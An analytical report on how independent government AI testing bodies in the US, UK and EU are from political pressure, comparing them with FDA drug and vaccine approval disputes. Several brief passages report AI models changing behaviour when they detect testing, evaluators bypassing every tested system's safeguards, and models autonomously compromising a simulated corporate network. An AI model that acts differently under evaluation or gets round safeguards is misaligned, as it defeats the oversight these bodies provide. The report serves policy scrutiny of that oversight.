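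He was right in his narrower complaint that CAISI no longer published results on party messaging. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* scored an earlier Moonshot model for party alignment in November 2025, but neither the GLM-5.2 report nor the Kimi K3 assessment included such a test. The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation of 1 May didn't include one either, so the June order can't have ended the practice. It is odd that the centre stopped publishing the one result the administration had specifically requested.

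Khanna wanted answers by 1 September. If Lutnick replied, his answers would be valuable because most of what outsiders know about the reasons for the pause comes from anonymous officials.

The centre has kept publishing since. NIST's list of its work includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. On 24 November the centre issued draft advice on measuring "uplift", or how much AI helps someone do a task, and invited comments until February 2027 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). The Associated Press overstated the case when it wrote on 8 November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

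However, all the model assessments on the list since the 2025 renaming are of Chinese models, with American ones included only for comparison. The last assessment before the renaming was a joint test with the British of a model its developer had not yet released. So the centre was already telling the public little about the dangers of individual American models before the order to pause. The published accounts don't show whether that order stopped reports that were in preparation or whether officials exempted Chinese models from it.

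### Closer to the White House

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. According to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), a Commerce official said the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary. Khanna used the word "ousted", which is stronger than Axios' account. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as the centre's acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but hadn't done so by early November.

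By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The new name reflects that change in vocabulary and is little evidence that anything else about the centre changed.

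The more important change was in who supervised the staff. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' summary, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), also says that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. That invitation makes the move look less like a White House takeover.

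The Associated Press story in November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), drew on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. They said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may well be the arrangement that The Information had described. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to Trump's new AI task force and a report on risks that he had commissioned.

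A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department made the move necessary. The events of June support this. If the people who test models are too far from the people who decide what to do about them, one remedy is to bring them closer. Supporters also told the Associated Press that the centre might gain prominence and funding. Transformer, which is not a defender of the administration, praised Britain's AISI for the close links between its staff and the prime minister. It would be inconsistent to admire those links in Britain but treat similar ones in the US as proof of corruption.

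Cairncross, who reportedly helped to order the pause in publication, would now supervise senior evaluators. An informal reporting line is hard for outsiders to examine because it may leave no record of who gave an instruction. The Commerce Department had weakened another protection in August by dropping the ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. Under a safer arrangement, CAISSI would send its findings directly to the White House but keep control over testing and publication. Bills before Congress would give the centre the legal basis it now lacks.

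The centre's funding makes it more dependent on its superiors' goodwill. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, while Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026. Both can be right, because Congress provides $10 million a year and a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, adds $5 million a year. Their comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. The Associated Press says CAISSI's budget is about an eighth of AISI's, and Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much as CAISSI, which imply AISI budgets of roughly $80 million and a little under $90 million respectively. When the loan runs out, CAISSI's budget will return to $10 million a year unless it gets more funding.

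### Has anyone altered a finding?

The documented changes are to the centre's leadership, remit, supervision and publications. None of these reports identifies a finding that an official changed, though the critics in the Associated Press story feared that findings "could be altered or muted" in future.

There is also some evidence that the published findings are sound. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and probably better than other open-weight models at resisting hijacking attempts. An evaluator trying to disparage Chinese products would be unlikely to write that. The assessment also found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of an American model released four months earlier. That fits the lag of four to seven months that UK AISI found in its separate tests of open-weight models,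 so the two governments' evaluators roughly agree.

They could compare findings publicly only because the models were Chinese and open-weight. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat many of the tests. Outsiders have no copy of an unreleased American model to test, and there is currently no CAISI report to compare with the developer's account.

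## How independent are the UK and EU bodies that test AI?

AISI has far more money than CAISSI and publishes alarming findings about leading American models, but it has little legal protection. The British government can move it, change its remit or replace its directors without asking Parliament. The EU's AI Office has powers over developers that AISI lacks, but it belongs to the European Commission, which is also trying to get Europeans to use more AI.

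### AISI's position in government

AISI is a unit inside a government department and has no legal identity of its own. No Act of Parliament sets out its duties, guarantees its budget or gives its staff a right to publish. Its directors lack removal protection, a legal rule that allows superiors to dismiss an official only for stated causes, such as misconduct. Ordinary employment law covers them, but the government can still move them to other work.

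AISI also can't make a developer hand over a model. In 2024, under the Conservative government, a Commons committee feared that the institute was having trouble getting models before release, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. The committee asked it to name the models it had tested, summarise the results and disclose whether it had requested changes. This information would still be useful, because outsiders can't tell how often AISI tests a model and publishes nothing.

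Funding is less of a problem. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI, nearly twice its reported annual budget of £66 million, but didn't say over what period it would be spent. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented the grant as part of a security package that would "help drive adoption across businesses and public services". The Treasury is therefore paying partly because it expects the work to increase the use of AI, and it can decline to renew the grant.

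### What the 2026 reorganisation changed

AISI worked alongside an adoption campaign long before July 2026. It was previously part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was responsible for AI growth as well as AI safety. Burnham abolished DSIT and divided its work among several departments.

Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported that the business department had taken over AI growth, investment and infrastructure, while AISI was grouped with AI adoption in the civil service. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, wrote that the culture department took over digital government, which includes the government's own AI incubator.

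The reorganisation moved AISI away from the officials who try to attract AI investors and closer to those who roll out AI inside government. If AISI staff found that outsiders could easily hijack an assistant used by thousands of civil servants, the finding would embarrass their own department. That department would also be best placed to withdraw the assistant quickly, which is an advantage of the arrangement.

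AISI is also less separate from the government's work on AI investment than it looks, because the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, serves in both the prime minister's office and the business department. He therefore has an interest in AI investment, public-sector adoption and AISI.

Dunlop, writing for the think tank Institute for Government, objected to the reorganisation on other grounds. She argued that it would take time and money, and that splitting AI between departments would make coordination harder. Nearly two months later, ministers admitted that they hadn't allocated some policy areas and that some staff didn't know where they would work. AISI's website still described it as part of the abolished department on 30 November. This is evidence of disruption, but neither Koopman nor Dunlop reported that the move had changed a test or a finding.

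### The renaming and the deals with developers

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, described a "revitalised" institute that would raise public confidence in AI and "drive its uptake across the economy". It also announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests.

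Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". But he said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although bias had been on its list in 2023. In a letter to the MP Chi Onwurah ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that other parts of his department were dealing with those subjects. The government had therefore publicly narrowed AISI's remit.

The change was smaller than critics of the new name might fear. In his letter, Kyle still allowed for the possibility that AI models themselves could become dangerous, not just the people misusing them. He also created a team to study criminal misuse and "instructed" AISI to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, open or closed. That instruction widened the testing, but it also shows that a minister could tell AISI what to test, and a later minister could use the same power to narrow the testing.

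The Anthropic partnership was the work of another part of government, the Sovereign AI unit. Under it, officials would explore how Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, could improve public services. The government said that it wanted similar agreements with other leading companies, and several followed:

- In July 2025 it signed a memorandum with OpenAI on using AI in public services, which also promised more technical cooperation with AISI.
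- In December 2025 it agreed a partnership with Google DeepMind that covered scientific research, public services and safety research with AISI.
- In January 2026 it chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for jobseekers.
- In October 2026 it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic would support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Google DeepMind would be a partner too.

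Some of the agreements commit the government more than others. It could abandon a memorandum to explore uses more easily than it could move a public service built on one company's model. The biosecurity lab may create the most awkward dependence, because AISI has to judge whether models from the companies providing the lab's credits could help someone make a biological weapon. The government is putting £100 million into the lab, so the credits could be worth £200 million at face value, although they would cost the companies less to provide.

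If AISI found a serious fault in one of these models, ministers would have to explain why they were relying on it, so they have a reason to prefer a mild or late finding. They also have a reason to want a thorough private assessment, because they would be using the model themselves. Pressure may therefore affect ministers' public statements more than AISI's private reports to them.

There is no evidence that any of these deals changed a finding. A useful check would be to compare how AISI treats companies with and without large government contracts, using the same tests and the same delay before publication. Outsiders can make this comparison only for assessments AISI releases.

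### Ties to the prime minister's office

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. When she stepped back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons, Narayan thanked her for building AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres, according to the Cabinet Office. One of AISI's leaders had therefore also worked on the government's growth programme.

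AISI has such ties to the Conservatives as well as Labour. Henry de Zoete, one of its two current directors, advised Rishi Sunak on AI when Sunak was prime minister.

These links probably help AISI get its warnings heard, whereas CAISI's staff reportedly struggled to get theirs heard in June. But someone who helped design a policy may find it harder to notice evidence against it, even if nobody pressures them. It would be safer for the people who sign off AISI's findings to have no part in the adoption campaign, and to brief the prime minister separately.

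A former government adviser's move to Anthropic has caused more open controversy. Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for Starmer's government, took a global lobbying role there while intending to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest" and asked what checks the government had made. ARIA is separate from AISI, so the case is not direct evidence about AISI's findings, but it does show how small a group of people moves between the government's AI policy work and the companies.

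### Has AISI published unwelcome results?

The best evidence that AISI is independent in practice would be a finding it published that ministers would have preferred to keep quiet. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 comes fairly close. AISI reported that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested, while Starmer's government was promoting AI as a source of growth and making deals with the companies that built some of those systems. However, the finding covered the industry as a whole, which is easier for ministers to accept than a warning about one supplier.

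AISI named the supplier in its report of 1 December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which would deter few attackers.

AISI also disclosed reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup mistake had given the models extra access at the start. Because AISI admitted its own mistake in a headline result, it is probably not hiding smaller ones.

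The report is weaker evidence that AISI would defy a developer or a minister. OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and AISI's result supported that rating. The government had also changed its message the day before, when Burnham warned MPs about losing control of AI. Contradicting a developer's reassuring claim just before the government signed a contract would be a much harder test of AISI's independence. AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI doesn't show that independence either, because the British government has no known stake in that Chinese model.

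Burnham's warning drew on the 29 November letter from AISI's directors. Because he had asked for the letter to be published, it is poor evidence of AISI's independence, but outsiders can compare it with his interpretation.

*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript of the exchange at the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. In the passages Burnham read out, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. But they called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build better AI without human involvement. They also believed, with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

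Burnham, to his credit, read out these qualifications, but the Prime Minister's Office was less careful. The summary at the top of its announcement said he had warned that AI "is advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control". The evaluators had treated it as an open question whether AI would reach that point. The summary therefore slightly overstated the danger, at a time when Burnham wanted support for an international agreement. Readers could notice this only because the government published the original, and they should want the same opportunity when a minister makes a reassuring claim.

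### What MPs proposed in *Guardrails for growth*

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praised AISI's work but described gaps around it. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing Labour Party, so the criticism did not come only from the government's opponents.

The committee's central complaint was that AISI depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or that developers will disclose incidents. If AISI judges a model dangerous and the developer disagrees, AISI can tell ministers, and ministers can try to persuade the company, but the committee found that the government lacked powers to restrict or halt a release.

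The committee identified ten gaps. Some concern evidence: the government has no statutory power to see models, nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, and developers have no duty to prove their models are safe before release. Others concern companies' internal practices, such as weak controls on models they use internally and poor protection for whistleblowers. The committee also wanted the government to define which harms are unacceptable, require companies to report incidents, and strengthen safeguards for irreversible releases.

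Independent verification would cover what model testing can't show, such as whether an AI company follows its own security rules. Companies currently decide whether to allow this verification.

The committee said that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. There is a good case for having a regulator separate from AISI enforce those decisions. If AISI's staff could also block a release, every alarming result would commit them to a dispute with a rich company and perhaps with ministers, which would give them a reason to soften their findings. Developers might also become more guarded with evaluators who could punish them.

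The main argument against separation is that there are few experts. A regulator with no testers of its own would have to rely on AISI, and if AISI stayed in the Cabinet Office, ministers could still influence the evidence the regulator received. A separate regulator would therefore need the right to ask for tests and see the full results, or to commission someone else to do the testing.

The MPs also want AI to spread through the economy. They hope Britain can export AI assurance services, and they argue that people won't use technology they don't trust. But they concluded that the government should have stronger powers to check AI.

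Ministers had been cautious before the report. When Byrne's committee asked about AI regulation in September, Narayan (2026) replied that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, Byrne said senior officials had admitted that the government still hadn't decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

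The government normally has two months to answer a committee's report, which would give it until mid-January 2027. It came closest to an early answer on 30 November, when Byrne questioned Burnham. Burnham said independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, and suggested these experts might work inside the companies. Byrne welcomed this, saying it echoed his committee's report.

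But Burnham presented it as a principle for international talks, and didn't promise a law giving AISI or anyone else access to models. His office said he had "asked" companies to be transparent and was "offering" them AISI's help with independent evaluation. A company could agree to both and still withhold a model it didn't want tested.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Union has given its evaluator the kind of powers that Byrne's committee found missing in Britain. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the AI Office can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself if the documents aren't enough. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect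 in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the Commission will use them against a company whose products it wants Europeans to adopt.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part test of accountability that helps to compare AISI and the AI Office. Outsiders must be able to see what the regulated party is doing, a competent body must be able to demand an explanation, and that body must be able to impose consequences. AISI can sometimes meet the first two conditions if the developer cooperates, while the AI Office has a legal basis for all three.

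But legal access doesn't guarantee a correct finding. Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and argues that even full access to a model's files and training records doesn't solve this. The AI Office needs skilled evaluators as much as AISI does.

The EU's AI Office also has a clearer dual mandate than AISI. It is part of the Commission's digital department and has no separate legal identity. Some of its units enforce the AI Act and study the safety of advanced models, while others support innovation and encourage companies and public bodies to use AI. The same commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has been responsible for both. The Commission decides on fines, so the people who would punish a developer also have to consider Europe's competitiveness and its trade relations with the US. The remit of CAISI, the AI Office's US counterpart,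 includes resisting foreign rules that burden American companies.

Developers can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which protects them against an overly harsh assessment. Members of the public would find it much harder to challenge a Commission decision not to investigate. The legal checks are therefore stronger against excessive enforcement than against weak enforcement, and the adoption campaign makes weak enforcement the more likely problem.

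The AI Act's main internal check on this is a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. Its members must be independent of AI developers, declare their interests publicly and not take instructions from anyone. They can advise the AI Office on testing methods and send it a "qualified alert" if they suspect a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert can lead the Office to test the model.

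This gives panel members more formal independence than AISI's staff have. A member who thinks the Commission is overlooking a danger has a recognised way to raise it without going to the press. But the Commission chooses the members, for renewable two-year terms, so anyone hoping for a second term has some reason not to annoy it. The Commission also doesn't have to use its powers when it receives an alert. Publishing each alert after a short delay, with dangerous details removed, would make alerts harder to ignore.

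The Commission's plan to simplify EU digital rules, announced in November 2025, affects the AI Office partly by proposing to postpone the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" uses, such as AI that helps to choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Some of these rules were due in August 2026 and could have been delayed until December 2027. The Commission said companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply, which was a real problem. A delay would not change any safety finding, but it would let companies sell these systems for longer before producing evidence of safety, which suited the adoption campaign. The proposal kept the main duties on developers of the most powerful models.

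The Commission also proposed to give the AI Office sole supervision of many AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National regulators would otherwise have supervised many of these products. The Commission had a practical reason, since 27 countries would struggle to hire enough experts and many were late in even naming their regulators. But the AI Act requires national regulators to be independent and unbiased, and a government that wanted lenient assessments couldn't easily arrange them in the other 26 countries. Under the proposal, developers of these products would mostly have to satisfy a single office inside the institution that runs the EU's campaign for AI adoption.

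## What do drug and vaccine approvals show about political pressure?

AI evaluators have existed for only a few years, so there is little record of how they respond to pressure. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, has a much longer record, and courts, auditors and journalists have reconstructed several cases in which politicians, companies or patients pressed it to reach a particular decision. This happened under presidents of both parties, and sometimes the aim was to keep a product off the market.

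### Who decides at the FDA

A company that wants to sell a new drug must first test it in people, normally in controlled trials that randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison treatment. FDA staff, including doctors and statisticians, then examine the data and write reviews. They can consult a committee of outside experts, whose votes are public but don't bind the agency.

At the FDA, the heads of the reviewing offices usually sign the decision on a drug. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the procedure for letting shops sell a new type of drug without a prescription. Two office directors sign if they agree, and the director of the Office of New Drugs decides if they don't. The head of the drug centre can also take over the decision. The president appoints the FDA commissioner and the health secretary, who rank above these officials.

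### Plan B and pressure to refuse

The FDA approved Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, as a prescription drug in 1999. In December 2003 the agency's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour of allowing sales without a prescription, and its review staff agreed. In May 2004, during George W. Bush's presidency, the acting head of the agency's drug centre rejected the change.

The two FDA office directors who would normally have signed the decision to reject over-the-counter sales of Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, disagreed with it and didn't sign. The director of the Office of New Drugs didn't sign either. GAO looked at 23 applications to switch a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale that the FDA's advisers had considered since 1994. Plan B's was the only one the FDA rejected after the advisers had recommended approval. The acting head of the FDA's drug center argued that younger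 teenagers were less mature and might take more sexual risks if they could buy the pill without a prescription, and that data on older teenagers couldn't settle the question. He admitted to GAO that this reason had never been used to refuse such an application before. Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether he had decided before the reviews were finished.

The FDA replied that senior managers often get involved in controversial decisions. GAO answered that the agency's other examples all concerned prescription drugs.

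GAO didn't examine contacts between the FDA and the rest of the government, so its report can't show whether the White House intervened. But in 2009 a federal court found that the FDA had "acted in bad faith and in response to political pressure", according to *Tummino v. von Eschenbach*, an account by the Center for Reproductive Rights, which brought the case.

There is also evidence that officials tried to influence the advice. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, FDA staff testified that the commissioner's office had put people without the usual expertise on the advisory committee. The committee still voted heavily in favour, so any attempt to change its advice failed. Susan Wood, who ran the FDA's women's health office, resigned in August 2005 over the continuing delays. She told the Los Angeles Times that the scientific review itself had worked and that the reviewers had largely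 agreed (*FDA's Actions on Pill Faulted*).

In 2006 the FDA let women 18 and over buy Plan B without a prescription, as Judge Edward Korman recounts in *Tummino v. Hamburg*. By 2011, under Barack Obama, it had concluded that Plan B was safe to sell without any age limit. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the agency, according to the FDA Law Blog (2013). The FDA commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, said publicly that the science supported wider sale but that Congress had given the secretary the authority to decide, as RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported.

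Judge Korman struck down the restrictions on emergency contraception in 2013. He called Sebelius's actions "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent" (quoted in the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Federal Judge Orders FDA to Broaden Access to Emergency Contraception*). The government dropped its appeal that July.

A Republican and a Democratic administration both kept the same pill from teenagers against the advice of FDA scientists. In 2004, an official inside the agency produced a new scientific argument for refusing, and outsiders learned how unusual that was only through an audit and a lawsuit. In 2011, the FDA's finding stayed unchanged, and the public knew who had overruled it.

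### Two decisions during the pandemic

In March 2020 Donald Trump promoted hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a possible "game changer" against COVID-19. On 28 March the FDA authorised its emergency use in some hospital patients. An emergency authorisation requires only that a product may be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks, so the FDA could act on thin evidence. Rick Bright, who led the agency that develops drugs for emergencies, had formally requested the authorisation. He later said in a whistleblower complaint that the health department had directed him to make the request and had then removed him for resisting wider use of the drug. The department disputed his account.

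The FDA revoked hydroxychloroquine's authorisation on 15 June, though Trump still favoured the drug. By then a large British trial, RECOVERY, had found that it didn't help. In the trial's final results, 27% of the 1,561 hospital patients given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of the 3,155 who received only usual care. The original decision had rested on judgement, which political pressure can sway more easily than the result of a trial that large.

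The second case concerned the standard for COVID-19 vaccines. FDA staff wanted manufacturers to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose before requesting emergency authorisation. That would make it very hard to authorise a vaccine before the November presidential election. The White House held up the guidance, and Trump said it sounded like "a political move". On 6 October the FDA published the standard anyway, among the papers for a meeting of its outside advisers. The White House cleared the guidance the same day.

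Three things probably helped the FDA hold out. It had already told the manufacturers what it expected. The heads of nine of them had publicly promised in September not to seek approval until large trials showed that their vaccines were safe and effective, since a vaccine the public distrusted would have been bad for business. And the staff had set the standard before anyone knew the results, so they couldn't have designed it to favour or block a particular product.

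Pressure returned in December, after the advisers voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, for Pfizer's vaccine. The Washington Post reported that the White House chief of staff had told the commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise it that day or resign. Hahn said this account of the conversation was untrue. The FDA had reportedly planned to authorise the vaccine the next morning but did so that evening, so any pressure at that point brought the decision forward by hours without changing the standard for authorisation.

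### Approving drugs against advice

Companies and patients, as well as politicians, can put pressure on the FDA. In 2016 the agency considered Sarepta's drug eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The main trial had only 12 patients. The drug was meant to restore a missing muscle protein, but after more than three years of treatment, patients had on average less than 1% of the normal amount. Dozens of patients, relatives and doctors asked the agency's outside advisers to support the drug. The advisers voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant based on a laboratory measure "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit.

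Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, approved eteplirsen over the objections of her own reviewers. One of them, Ellis Unger, appealed, but the commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock. Along with the approval, the FDA released the internal arguments, including the reviewers' reasons for thinking the evidence too weak.

Aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, was a less clear-cut case. Biogen stopped two identical trials in 2019 because they looked likely to fail, but its later analysis seemed to show a benefit in one of them. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven said no and one was uncertain. An FDA statistician also objected. In June 2021 the agency approved aducanumab through the accelerated route because the drug removed a protein called amyloid from the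 brain, and three of the advisers then resigned.

In 2022 congressional investigators described the FDA's approval process for aducanumab as "rife with irregularities", including unusually close work between FDA staff and Biogen. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so although the process was poor, it remains unclear whether the FDA's leaders were wrong about what the drug could do.

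### The FDA in 2026

The most recent disputes started in May 2025, when Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, overruled reviewers who had supported wider approval of COVID-19 vaccines from Novavax and Moderna. He limited the vaccines to older people and those with a medical condition that put them at higher risk, arguing that the benefit to healthy younger people had become uncertain. As with Plan B, the pressure was towards refusing approval. The FDA later posted his memos.

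Marty Makary, the commissioner who had picked Prasad, left in May 2026 after 13 months. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. made the decision and the White House approved it, according to a summary of Associated Press reporting in This Was News' *News on May 12, 2026*. Makary had angered drug company executives, vaping lobbyists and opponents of abortion, so it's hard to isolate one cause for his departure.

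Makary has since given his own account. In a Politico interview relayed by Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims* (2026), he said that White House and health department aides had pressed him to get "more vapes approved". The White House didn't immediately respond. Makary has an obvious interest in this version, since drug companies and FDA staff had complained about how he ran the agency. Shortly before he left, the FDA abruptly changed course and authorised some fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes. If his account is right, the pressure changed at least one decision and he still lost his job.

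The "national priority vouchers" that Makary created, which the FDA announced in June 2025, raise a different problem. They promised some drugs a review in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. A drug could qualify by meeting a large medical need, but also by being made in the United States or being affordable. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that 22 drugs received vouchers and 12 of them were approved, several at least eight months sooner. Critics suspected that the administration was rewarding companies that had met Trump's demands for lower prices. Others objected at a public hearing in June (RAPS, *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA’s CNPV program*).

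The FDA said that voucher drugs had to meet the usual standards and that the relevant centre, not the special council that discussed them, made the final decision. McGovern's account gives no evidence that an unsafe drug was approved, though twelve drugs are too few to judge by and some safety problems take years to appear. But the scheme let companies earn a faster safety review by offering things unrelated to safety, such as a lower price.

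In November Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the voucher scheme, but the health department denied this. McGovern notes that career scientists were again in charge of the timetable for the nine drugs still in it. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that the agency also appeared to have stopped publishing its letters explaining why it turned a drug down. Those letters help outsiders check whether the FDA treats similar drugs alike, so for this purpose their loss may matter more than the end of the vouchers.

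The FDA still has no permanent head. In August Trump chose Heidi Overton, a White House aide, but he withdrew the nomination in November when Republican senators wavered (Scripps News, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). On 30 November Kennedy named his adviser Sara Brenner, who had earlier pushed for more scrutiny of the Novavax vaccine, as acting commissioner (Scripps News, *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). Some analysts now expect the FDA to have no full-time chief for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, 2026). The Senate can block a nominee it doesn't trust, but that does little good if the administration can keep appointing temporary heads.

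The FDA also had over 1,000 unfilled jobs in November after many staff left in 2025, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). Whatever the reason for the departures, the remaining reviewers have less time for each drug.

### What happens just before a deadline

Individual cases can't show how often pressure leads to a worse decision. The best numbers come from research on deadlines, which Congress imposed on the FDA in 1992 after complaints that it was too slow. Drug companies agreed to pay fees for extra reviewers, and in return the FDA had to finish 90% of its reviews within six months for priority drugs and twelve months (later ten) for others. If the FDA missed the target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars.

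*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later needing a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind. The withdrawal figure is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

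*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the work with more years of data. It first confirmed that the deadlines had changed the FDA's behaviour. Among priority drugs still awaiting a decision, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no sixth-month peak before the deadlines.

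Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning, compared with other drugs. Carpenter and colleagues describe these as increases in probability, which slightly overstates them. If 10% of other drugs get a black-box warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 implies that about 27% of the deadline drugs do, which is 2.7 times as many. The link between deadline approvals and discontinued forms of a drug, such as a particular tablet, was statistically significant in 2008 but not in 2012.

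There are good reasons to doubt these findings. Three FDA officials, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, questioned how robust the 2008 results were that same year, and Schick and colleagues did so in a later study. Carpenter also could not assign drugs to deadlines at random in either of his studies. Reviewers may approve the straightforward drugs early and argue about the doubtful ones until time runs out, in which case the drugs approved at the last minute would have had more problems anyway.

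Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly address that problem by studying the calendar instead of official deadlines. December accounted for about 15% of US approvals and 21% of those in their sample of other countries, compared with the 8% an even spread would give. Approvals in China, Japan and South Korea also rose just before Lunar New Year, while those in the US and Europe didn't. Drugs approved during these surges later had more reported side effects, including deaths. There is no obvious reason why riskier drugs would come up for approval before a holiday, and Cohen and colleagues found no sign that December's drugs were more novel or that companies had timed their applications. However, side-effect reports are an imperfect measure of safety, because widely used drugs attract more of them whether or not they are more dangerous.

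Together, these studies make it fairly likely that rushing causes some harm, though its size is uncertain. Both papers suggest that hurried reviewers may get details wrong, such as the dose or the warnings on the label, so the harm may not come mainly from approving drugs that the FDA should have refused. The reviews may have suffered even though nobody told the reviewers what to find.

### Does caution cost more lives?

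A critic of the FDA could accept all of this and still want faster approvals. Delaying a good drug can kill patients just as approving a bad one can, but only the deaths from the bad drug make the news. Officials who fear blame will therefore be too cautious, and a politician who hurries them may save lives.

This is a serious objection, and there is evidence for it. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews since 1992 had brought benefits worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety had taken at most about 56,000 years. The first figure is an economic gain converted into years of life, not a count of patients saved, but the gap is large. Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but conceded that they couldn't observe the benefits of having the drugs sooner. They wrote that a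 rush could leave the public better off if regulators are generally too strict.

They also doubted that regulators' incentives all favour caution. People can see at once how many drugs an agency approves, while side effects can take years to emerge, and both companies and patient groups usually argue for approval. Whether the bias towards caution or the bias towards approval is stronger probably varies with the drug.

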